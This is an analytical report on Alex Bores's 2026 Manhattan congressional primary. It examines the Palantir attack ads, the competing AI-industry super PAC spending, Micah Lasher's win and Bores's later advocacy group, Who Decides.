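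That is a fair description of Los Angeles but not of San Francisco, which Smith had mentioned and where parking is notoriously hard to find. Waymo also carries passengers in Atlanta, which gets about as much rain as New York. Bores did support further testing, and he acknowledged that nobody had worked out what to do about drivers who would lose their jobs. He raised the idea of continuing to require medallions, the permits for New York's yellow cabs, for a generation, so that drivers who had put their savings into them wouldn't lose everything at once.

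Gelinas then said New York had only anecdotes about driverless cars, not reported data, and asked whether the RAISE Act's reporting rules could be a model. Bores agreed at once and called himself "a data guy". Her suggestion would have been a better answer to Smith's question than the story about the rain, and it was much closer to Bores's own legislation.

### Texts, mail and television

Leading the Future did most of its spending against Bores in these months. Think Big had spent just over $1 million on its first two ads by mid-February. Brown and colleagues put the total at $7.6 million on June 17, so more than four-fifths of the spending came in the last four months of the campaign.

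The super PAC paid to repeat its attacks many times. Saltonstall wrote in February that it had "inundated mailboxes and television screens", including on the Upper West Side, with claims including that Bores was an "expert in hypocrisy". By May, Gelinas was getting several text messages a day and a flyer on most days about, as she put it to Bores, "what a terrible person you are". Bores, who also votes in the district, said he got them too. Gelinas thought that someone who hadn't been following the race might have heard nothing else about it.

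By June the group was making a new accusation, that Bores had been bought. A Think Big ad during a televised debate on June 4 claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. Leading the Future told the Associated Press that he was the only candidate in the race who was bought and paid for. Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress, as his group had predicted "from day one".

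The new charge had an advantage over the Palantir one because the spending in Bores's favor was real and recent. But that spending doesn't show he was "bought." The money went to independent groups he couldn't legally direct, and he had written the RAISE Act before they spent anything on him. Leading the Future's own donors also had a corporate interest in the result.

The group went further on the day of the primary, arguing in a statement to The New Republic that Anthropic and its allies had started the spending war, according to the magazine's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. The dates contradict this, since Think Big had already run two ads against Bores when a Public First affiliate released one defending him in February.

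Leading the Future may have dropped the subject of Palantir because it was helping Bores. The attacks brought him press coverage and set him apart from the other Democrats running against Trump, as The Verge Today argued in May. But the outside money would have been an attractive subject anyway, and the group hasn't explained the change.

The ads attacking Bores over his work at Palantir were easy to mock, but some people who mocked them got the facts wrong. Crooked Media's *This Candidacy Is a Test Case for AI Regulation* (2026), the description of the Favreau episode, asks why Palantir is "currently running attack ads against him" for having worked at Palantir. Palantir was not running any ads and, as a federal contractor, could not legally have paid for them. Listeners who believed the description had a simpler and more damning story than the real one, which helped Bores.

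### Palantir employees on the ads

The two current and three former employees who spoke to Fast Company about the ads were more interested in the motive than in the details of Bores's work. Several said the campaign had less to do with immigration than with politics inside the technology industry. One former employee said that "nothing says 'principled stance' like a founder denouncing their own company's employees" for the company's own choices. An anonymous former Biden administration official agreed that the ads were "almost certainly" a response to Bores's AI legislation.

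Developments Today, summarizing the Fast Company article, adds that employees had set up a Slack channel to share the campaign material they received. WIRED reports that staff had already spent weeks pressing Palantir's leaders about the company's work with ICE, and that Karp had answered in a prerecorded video.

The five people's comments are good evidence that some people at Palantir resented the ads, but weak evidence about whether the ads were accurate. The five chose to talk to a reporter about ads that annoyed them, while colleagues who thought the ads were fair, or who didn't care, had much less reason to come forward. Five people also can't represent a company with thousands of employees, and they didn't supply records of what Bores had worked on.

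Some of them said that Palantir's approach to ICE had changed since he left. If so, it is unfair to judge his decision to work there by what the company did in 2026, but a later change doesn't explain why he stayed until 2019.

### What his rivals attacked

His opponents mostly attacked him over AI money. In *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist*, Izaguirre (2026) reported that Bores was the main target in the June 4 debate hosted by the local channel PIX11. Within moments, Lasher accused him of telling "half the story" by complaining that an AI company was spending millions to defeat him while keeping quiet about Anthropic and a "crypto billionaire" who were spending to elect him. Schlossberg then said that the regulation Bores proposed was "a dream come true" for technology companies because it would give them too much control.

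"With friends like these, who needs Republicans?" Bores replied. He said that "Trump disinformation" was coming from inside the party.

That was unfair to Lasher, who was right that AI and crypto money was also supporting Bores. But he described the money against Bores loosely. Nearly all of it came from investors and OpenAI's president, and the only AI company that gave was Perplexity, which gave a small amount. Schlossberg's charge that the RAISE Act was a dream come true for technology companies is harder to judge. The final act does let each company choose its own thresholds for dangerous risk, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it after Hochul signed it. But technology companies had spent heavily lobbying against the stricter bill that Bores first passed, which suggests they did not welcome it.

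In Izaguirre's short news report on the long debate, no rival brought up Palantir. Someone may have mentioned the company in passing, but it was evidently not one of the main attacks. In January the criticism had come from Think Big and Arc of Justice, the civil rights nonprofit.

The other candidates had good reasons to avoid the subject. Think Big was already paying to tell voters about Palantir, and a Democrat who repeated the claim would have been siding with Trump's donors in a district whose voters detest Trump. Bores's reply to Lasher and Schlossberg showed that he was ready to say so. When Gelinas asked him in May whether any of his opponents supported the negative campaign, he laughed and said, "That's a question for them." Lasher's argument also raised the same doubt, that Bores was too close to the technology industry, without requiring Lasher to discuss Bores's work at Palantir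 ten years earlier.

The debate was fiercer than the differences on AI policy justified. George Conway, the fourth candidate on the stage, called it a "triangular firing squad". Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and after winning the primary he pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores, according to Fortune (2026). Their clearest difference was over data centers.

Bores and Lasher agreed on so much that Bores had to argue he would be better at the job. Max asked him in May how he differed from Lasher apart from his knowledge of AI. Bores said he had passed 32 bills to Lasher's seven, and that he had worked in both the private and public sectors, while Lasher had been mostly in government. He also thought he was the only candidate who had held a top secret security clearance. He did not name Palantir, but he was presenting his work there as a qualification, since most of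 his private-sector experience was at the company and the clearance probably came from his federal work there.

### Expertise or complicity

Bores's supporters presented his background as evidence of expertise. Our Revolution, a progressive group that grew out of Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, endorsed him and said that he understood AI "in a way almost no one else in Congress does". It cited his computer science degree and his place on TIME magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI. He was one of three elected officials on the list and was included because of his bill, so his place there is better evidence of his reputation as a legislator than of his technical expertise.

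Others saw his work at Palantir as complicity, and readers of the West Side Rag interview argued about it in the comments. "Not voting for someone who worked on Peter Thiel's panopticon," one wrote in a comment that had a score of 19 on the site. The same reader later objected that Palantir hadn't changed its mission before Bores left. In another comment, also with a score of 19, a reader argued that Bores had the credentials to control AI, "like him or not", and that the ads showed the donors were scared.

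A third reader came closest to Bores's own message. This reader wouldn't vote for a Palantir employee, but would vote for someone who "walked away from that kind of paycheck" to regulate the industry. For a voter like that, his expertise counts only if his account of leaving is true. His reason for quitting therefore mattered more than anything he had built at the company, so the Bloomberg report about his exit interview was potentially more damaging than the ads.

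Both readings can be true, because Bores learned how federal agencies combine people's data by working for a company that sold them the software to do it. The stronger version of the complicity argument is that he stayed for two years after the press reported that deportation officers could use Palantir's system. The expertise argument is weaker than his supporters made it sound, because his years at Palantir had little to do with the AI models he wanted to regulate. It is strongest on privacy and government contracts, which got far less attention in the campaign than the risk of extinction.

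No public poll appears to have measured whether Bores's time at Palantir made NY-12 voters more or less likely to support him, or whether they saw it as a qualification. The closest thing is the campaign's own polling, which showed more support for Bores among people given "negative information" about him, according to The Verge Today.

The campaign may have asked voters whom they supported, read them attacks on Bores, and then asked again, as pollsters often do. If his support rose, the attacks probably helped him, at least during the interview. Or the campaign may have compared voters who remembered seeing attacks with voters who didn't. People who remember political ads tend to follow politics closely, and they might have liked Bores anyway. Without the questions or the number of people interviewed, it is impossible to tell which. Campaigns tend to share the polls that make them look good.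 "Negative information" could also mean Palantir, AI or his donors.

Comments on the West Side Rag interview suggest that the ads backfired with some people. Several readers said the attacks had made them more interested in Bores, and one thought the super PAC had "overplayed their hand". But these readers had chosen to read a long interview with him, so they were hardly typical. Another reader wrote "I'm starting to like him" because of all the texts telling people not to vote for him, but lost interest on reaching his 30-second pitch about fighting Trump.

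## The money behind Bores, the June vote and what followed

By the end of March 2026, Think Big had spent about $2.4 million against Bores, five times as much as the largest super PAC supporting him had spent. These figures come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker of campaign filings. By primary day, June 23, his supporters had spent about twice as much as Think Big. Some of them worked for or had invested in AI companies, so his rivals could question whether he really opposed the industry.

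### The groups that supported him

Jobs and Democracy PAC spent the most. It works in Democratic races for Public First, a network that former Democratic congressman Brad Carson of Oklahoma runs to counter Leading the Future. The PAC had raised $20.7 million by September 30, according to Transformer. About 94% of that came from Public First's organizations, chiefly the nonprofit Public First Action. Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic, gave $100,000. More than four-fifths of the super PAC's independent expenditures in the 2026 elections went to help Bores.

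Public First Action, a nonprofit, doesn't have to name its donors, so the money for Jobs and Democracy PAC's ads can be traced only as far as that group. Leading the Future, by contrast, names the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz's founders in its filings. Vlasto therefore had reason to complain about "dark money", though his own network includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, that also keeps its donors secret.

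Anthropic is the best-known donor to Public First Action. It gave $20 million in February 2026, and many people assumed the money would pay for election ads. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to elect or defeat candidates at any level of government.

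If Public First Action kept to that condition, Anthropic's money did not pay for the ads supporting Bores. The organization had enough other money to fund them. Carson told the Associated Press that it had raised $30 million before Anthropic gave anything, about twice the highest estimate of what Jobs and Democracy PAC spent on Bores. Anthropic's $20 million could still have helped indirectly if it paid for public education that Public First Action had planned to fund itself, freeing that money for elections. The amount freed depends on what the nonprofit would otherwise have spent on education, which only its managers know.

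Reporters and candidates often overlooked this distinction. At the June 4 debate, Lasher said that Anthropic was "spending a million dollars to elect him" (Fortune, 2026). He was wrong about both the spender and the amount, since Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $3.5 million on Bores by then. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, wrote that the two companies had spent the $27 million themselves. But OpenAI's president gave his own money to Leading the Future, and Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in the race.

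In early June, Transformer counted 56 personal contributions to Bores from people at Anthropic, worth $186,000, and 21 from people at OpenAI, worth $57,500. OpenAI's president was one of the main donors to the group trying to defeat Bores.

DREAM NYC, a smaller super PAC, depended even more on one Anthropic employee, Daniel Ziegler. He gave $290,000 of the $402,510 it had raised by March 31, according to Transformer. Most of the rest came from Dylan Mavrides of the trading firm Jane Street. By June 4 the group had spent $581,549, all to support Bores. The treasurer named on its June report to the FEC (2026) also signed Jobs and Democracy PAC's filings. This is weak evidence that the same people ran both groups, because professional treasurers often work for many committees.

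Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and an investor in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million. His super PAC, You Can Push Back, had reported spending $1.9 million of it by early June. Larsen told Brown and colleagues in a statement that he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. The threats came from Leading the Future, not OpenAI itself, but OpenAI's president provides much of the group's funding.

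Guardrails Alliance entered the race last and had the least to do with the AI business. It registered as a super PAC in May and had raised $5 million by mid-June, according to *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026). Its backers included current and former technology workers, the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors and the Working Families Party. On June 18, five days before the primary, it spent its first $250,000 on two videos supporting Bores.

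### Whether their ads answered the Palantir charge

Think Big had told voters that Bores built and sold technology for ICE. His allies mostly responded by talking about who was paying for the message. The Public First affiliate that defended him in February attacked "right-wing billionaires" trying to buy the seat. The narrator of one Guardrails Alliance video said that "AI oligarchs and one of Trump's biggest donors" were spending millions on it and asked viewers to "send them a message". None of these lines addresses what Bores worked on at Palantir or why he left.

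This was probably good strategy. An ad explaining that Bores had worked for the Justice Department and the CDC would have had to repeat the accusation, and some viewers would have heard it for the first time. The groups also had little evidence of their own, and because coordination rules barred them from working with his campaign on a detailed defense, they could use only what he had already said in public. A voter who wanted to check the charge had to find a news article or one of his podcast interviews.

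Bores left Palantir for another technology company, then worked at a third, and ran for office three years after leaving Palantir. Some sympathetic journalists simplified this history. Wimbish called him a former Palantir employee who "quit the industry for public service", which makes him sound more like a whistleblower than he has claimed to be.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for the money supporting Bores range from $10.8 million, in *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, to $21 million, in a statement that Leading the Future gave to The New Republic. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (using a count by Politico) and Rogelberg give figures in between. Transformer's *Think Big* and its page on Jobs and Democracy PAC give the latest totals for the two biggest spenders.

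| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* | $10.8 million | $8.1 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC and Think Big, to June 22 |
| NOTUS | About $13 million | About $8 million | The Public First and Leading the Future networks, as of primary night |
| Transformer | $15.03 million | $8.16 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC and Think Big, to December 1 |
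| City & State | About $18 million | About $8 million | Adds Larsen's super PAC and other groups linked to Anthropic, as of primary night |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | AI safety super PACs together, as of June 26 |
| The New Republic | $21 million | Not given | Leading the Future's count of five super PACs, on June 23 |

The sources agree on how much was spent against Bores because Think Big spent all of it. The money supporting him came from several groups, and much of it arrived very late. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported a running total of $3.9 million for the race on June 9, according to a notice on the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Think Big reported a total of $6.47 million to the FEC for the same day. Over the next 13 days, Jobs and Democracy PAC added almost $7 million and Think Big added less than $2 million, so an early June total of the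 spending for Bores would be far too low by the end of the month.

Most of the remaining difference comes from how many groups each estimate counts. Larsen's $3.5 million, DREAM NYC's $580,000 and the first Guardrails Alliance purchase come to about $4.3 million. Adding that to the $13 million NOTUS reported for Public First gives a little over $17 million, close to Politico's $18 million, while adding it to Transformer's $15 million gives a little over $19 million, which is Rogelberg's figure. Both sums could be somewhat low, since DREAM NYC and Guardrails Alliance may have spent more in the last days. Leading the Future's $21 million is not far above this range, but it attributed all five super PACs to "Anthropic and its allies", which is an odd description of a teachers' union.

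That leaves a gap of about $2 million in the figures for Jobs and Democracy PAC alone. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks implies about $13.1 million from the PAC, while Transformer lists $15.03 million. Duplicate entries may explain part of the gap. Citation Needed lists at least three digital ad purchases by the PAC on June 15 for exactly $294,142 each. These could be separate purchases, or one that the PAC reported more than once. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, an amended filing automatically replaces the earlier version, but this wouldn't catch a duplicate that wasn't marked as an amendment.

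If two of the three entries are duplicates, they account for nearly $600,000 of the gap. Jobs and Democracy PAC also corrected its filings in March, when it changed $1 million of reported spending against Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois to zero. But the PAC had spent $20.1 million in total by the end of September, so Transformer's higher figure is possible. The safest estimate is that the PAC spent between $13 million and $15 million on Bores, and that all his outside supporters together spent between $17 million and $21 million.

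### The industry's target and its beneficiary

Bores's claim that the AI industry was trying to stop him was a fair description of the race in March, when Think Big had spent far more than his supporters. The two sides had spent nearly the same amount by the start of June. His supporters together probably moved ahead in the second week of June, and by June 19 Jobs and Democracy PAC alone had spent more than Think Big.

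Schlossberg, one of his rivals, told Bores at a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" that had nothing to do with standing up to Trump's donors. The line was effective because Bores's best argument was that voters should judge him by who was spending against him, and they could reasonably consider who was funding his support as well.

Bores answered in a statement to Brown and colleagues that the race had begun with AI donors pledging $10 million to stop him after he passed his law. People who favored regulation, he said, had then joined together against those donors. He described the race as "one ideology versus another" rather than a fight between two companies. Carson also called it a contest between "two philosophical movements" that both had wealthy supporters.

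He was right that Leading the Future attacked first, Public First followed, and Larsen and Guardrails Alliance came in later. Union support also makes it hard to describe his backing as one company's project. But he exaggerated in saying that "everyone who supports AI regulation" had united behind him, because Lasher supported regulation too. Anthropic's staff and investors may sincerely want strict safety rules and also own shares in a company that would meet those rules more easily than some of its competitors.

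Leading the Future opposed Bores's original bill but accepted the version that became law, according to Brown and colleagues, and it kept spending millions against him for months afterward. Alyssa Cass, Bores's spokesperson, told The New Republic that the group wanted members of Congress to see that regulating AI would lead to "complete political destruction". The timing of the spending fits her explanation better than a dispute about the text of the law.

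### The result

Lasher won with 40,106 votes (39%) to Bores's 35,822 (35%), a margin of 4,284. These totals are from 11:50 p.m. on election night, as reported in *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026). The certified totals would differ somewhat because they also include mail and affidavit ballots that officials processed later. City & State gives Schlossberg 11%, Nina Schwalbe 7% and George Conway 6%.

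More than three-fifths of voters chose someone other than Lasher. New York City uses ranked-choice voting in primaries for city offices but not for Congress. Supporters of the trailing candidates therefore couldn't name a second choice, and nobody knows which of the two front-runners they would have preferred.

City & State reported the result as a victory for the West Side. Lasher represented the Upper West Side in the Assembly, and Bores the East Side. Nadler's political base was also on the West Side. In 2022, after redistricting put him in the same district as Carolyn Maloney, he beat her easily, even though she was a longtime East Side congresswoman and much better known than Bores.

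### Spending per vote

The percentages imply that about 103,000 people voted. According to Rogelberg, the AI groups and their allies spent $27 million, or about $260 per vote. According to Sledge, the two main networks spent $21.3 million, or about $210 per vote.

These averages show how much money was spent on a small electorate, but they don't show what it cost to change a voter's mind. The average would still be $260 if the ads had changed no one's vote. Many of those voters would have chosen the same candidate without seeing an ad. The ads also reached people who didn't vote, and the two sides were pushing voters in opposite directions, so some of the spending may have canceled out.

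Outside groups spent about $500 for each vote that Bores received, based on Politico's total, while the super PAC supporting Lasher spent about $250 for each of his. This doesn't mean that ads for Lasher worked twice as well, because he started with different advantages and also benefited from Think Big's ads against Bores, which the $250 figure excludes.

The margin is more useful for judging whether the attacks could have mattered. Bores would have won if 2,143 of Lasher's voters, about 2% of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. Think Big could have decided the race by moving only that many people, at about $3,800 each, and an effect that small would be very difficult to detect in an ordinary poll. It is equally possible that the ads drew enough attention to Bores to win him more votes than they lost him.

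### Other explanations for Lasher's win

Most of the people who usually matter in a Manhattan primary supported Lasher. Nadler and Hochul, who had both employed him, had endorsed him and stood beside him on election night. Mayor Zohran Mamdani and City Council Speaker Julie Menin, who both live in the district, did not endorse Bores or anyone else.

Michael Bloomberg, another former employer, also put $10 million into the race. NOTUS reports that the money went through a super PAC he backed. Rogelberg calls it a contribution to Lasher, but federal law would not allow a gift of that size to a candidate. If Politico's total is right, the outside money was evenly split, with about $18 million supporting Bores and about $18 million supporting Lasher or attacking Bores. Think Big wasn't trying to elect Lasher in particular, and some voters it turned against Bores may have gone to Schlossberg or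 Conway. Still, Bores had a lot of money on his side, so it is incomplete to say that AI money overwhelmed him. Any claim that he wasted an enormous advantage also has to account for Bloomberg's spending.

Some voters thought Lasher would be better at the job. Tara Innes, who volunteered for his campaign, told Gothamist that he was "the most knowledgeable on policy" and that she trusted him to be the most effective. Her reasons had nothing to do with AI or Palantir, though a campaign volunteer is hardly a typical voter. Innes lives in Stuyvesant Town, on the East Side, so Lasher had support outside his own neighborhood.

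Voters who wanted AI regulation could choose Lasher, who had also backed the RAISE Act and took a stricter line than Bores on data centers. This made it hard for Bores to turn concern about AI into votes for himself, and would have done so even if AI had been voters' main concern.

AI probably wasn't the main concern of most voters in NY-12. Rogelberg cites a national survey by David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, in which more than 6,000 respondents placed AI 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had grown more than that of any other. Voters there may have cared more about AI because they had seen months of ads about AI donors. But most of them had also seen rents rise and federal agents on the news, and every candidate was promising to act on both.

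### How people read the result

Leading the Future didn't celebrate Bores's loss. When Axios asked about it, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, took this as a sign that Leading the Future knew it wasn't responsible for the loss. A simpler explanation is that the winner also favored AI regulation, so it would have been awkward to call his nomination a victory.

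NOTUS still described the race as one of the network's first wins in a competitive election, and City & State named OpenAI among the night's winners. The primary was a win if Leading the Future wanted to punish Bores, who lost, but it made little difference if the goal was to have fewer supporters of AI regulation in Congress.

Calvin argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores did rise, but that is weak evidence that the attacks caused it. He had announced his campaign less than a month before the network named him as its target, and a state legislator running against a Kennedy would usually start low and gain as voters learned his name. By the end, he also had millions of dollars in supportive advertising.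 Calvin's organization favors AI regulation, so he had reason to prefer the explanation that attacking supporters of regulation backfires.

Bores told his supporters that "we made a mark that won't soon be forgotten". He also said he hadn't entered the race "to make a point about AI", but that some of the most powerful people on the planet had decided to make an example of him. This was consistent with what his campaign had said in the spring. In these remarks, he did not repeat his May warning that a defeat would scare other politicians away from the subject.

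In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. No AI super PAC had spent money to support him, which supported his claim to independence. Think Big's attacks on his closest rival may have helped him, but he hadn't asked for them and couldn't have stopped them.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg he thought both networks had fallen short. Leading the Future had failed to stop a supporter of regulation from winning, and Public First could not claim to have elected a champion of AI regulation. He saw the spending as partly a signal to other politicians of what would happen if they took up the issue. On that view, the result in Manhattan matters less than how legislators elsewhere interpret it. He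 thought it was too early to call either strategy a success or a failure.

None of these people attributed the result to Bores's work at Palantir. Reporters had mostly asked them about AI money, so his Palantir work may still have had an effect. But either side would have had some reason to share private polling that showed the ICE ads had decided the race. Leading the Future could have used the polling to frighten other candidates with similar careers.

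### Whether Leading the Future tried it again

Through December 1, 2026, Think Big made independent expenditures on 17 candidates, according to Transformer's data, and supported all of them except Bores. It spent $8.16 million against him, over two-fifths of its total. The most it spent on any other candidate was $1.43 million, to support Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois.

Its Republican counterpart, American Mission, had not opposed any Republican by June 22, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. The only spending against a Republican in that tracker was $98,000 from Public First's side. Nonprofits such as Build American AI can run issue ads without reporting them to the FEC as independent expenditures, so these filings don't cover everything. But another effort as large as the one against Bores would have been difficult to hide.

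The network could have afforded one. It had $31.5 million left at the end of June, after giving Think Big and American Mission another $10 million each, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It kept paying for ads about subjects other than AI, but those ads praised candidates.

One possible reason is that Leading the Future decided the attacks on Bores had brought him too much sympathy and too many donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action took in $20 million in the ten days to June 30, a period that included the primary, and that its organizers credited a backlash against such spending. Leading the Future may also have thought one example was enough, or lacked another suitable target, since few candidates for Congress had written a major AI law and fewer still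 had worked at Palantir. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that it was "hard to see another battle like this particular one on the horizon".

### Who Decides

Bores and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, started a nonprofit called Who Decides on September 15, 2026. It had raised $10 million by then and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027, according to *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026). He wants it to bring together the AI advocacy groups that Democrats already trust, help them develop their own policies, and find "a shared floor" of proposals they can all support before the 2028 presidential election.

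Bores told Gioino that voters already have "an answer key in their head" on issues such as Medicare, but that on AI even the questions remain unsettled. Who Decides plans to work in 11 battleground states through organizations already active there. Bores said he couldn't outspend Leading the Future and wasn't trying to. His model is closer to the coalition for the RAISE Act, which he said included 55 organizations with interests ranging from AI policy to chatbots in schools.

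His experience as a candidate seems to have influenced this plan more than his training in computer science. Who Decides is meant to solve the political problem that people who worry about AI often don't vote on it, which was true in the election Bores had just lost. Its first poll found the same thing. Ashley Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported for Semafor that the 1,502 registered voters surveyed in September ranked AI last of 13 issues. Half said AI was moving too fast, and voters in both parties agreed that the public should decide its future rather than Silicon Valley billionaires.

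The last finding is less informative than it looks, because hardly anyone would choose billionaires over the public when asked. The low ranking is more credible, because it was inconvenient for an organization that wants AI to be a major issue in 2028.

Bores also told Gioino that 80% of Americans want more regulation of AI. Gioino cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March 2026 in which a smaller majority, 65%, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. Bores may have been thinking of the 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% favored keeping AI safety rules, which isn't quite the same as wanting more of them.

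By his count, seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, and 16 members of Congress had done so in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. All were Democrats. This doesn't fit well with his warning in May. Both statements served his interests, first as a candidate asking for votes and then as the head of a new organization asking for money. A private conversation is also much easier for a politician than sponsoring a bill.

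The press still mentions Palantir when introducing him. Gioino's article opens by calling him a former Palantir engineer. On December 4, the legal news outlet Legal AF published *Palantir INSIDER Turns Against Big Tech*, an interview with him by Somil Trivedi of Court Accountability Action. According to its introduction, working at Palantir gave him "unique insights into AI safety", and he left "in order to pursue public office and regulate the AI industry".

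Those are the outlet's words, and they contradict the account Bores has given since 2022. He has said he quit over the ICE contract, and he didn't run for office until three years later. The new version doesn't mention ICE, so it leaves out the part of his story that Think Big spent its money attacking.
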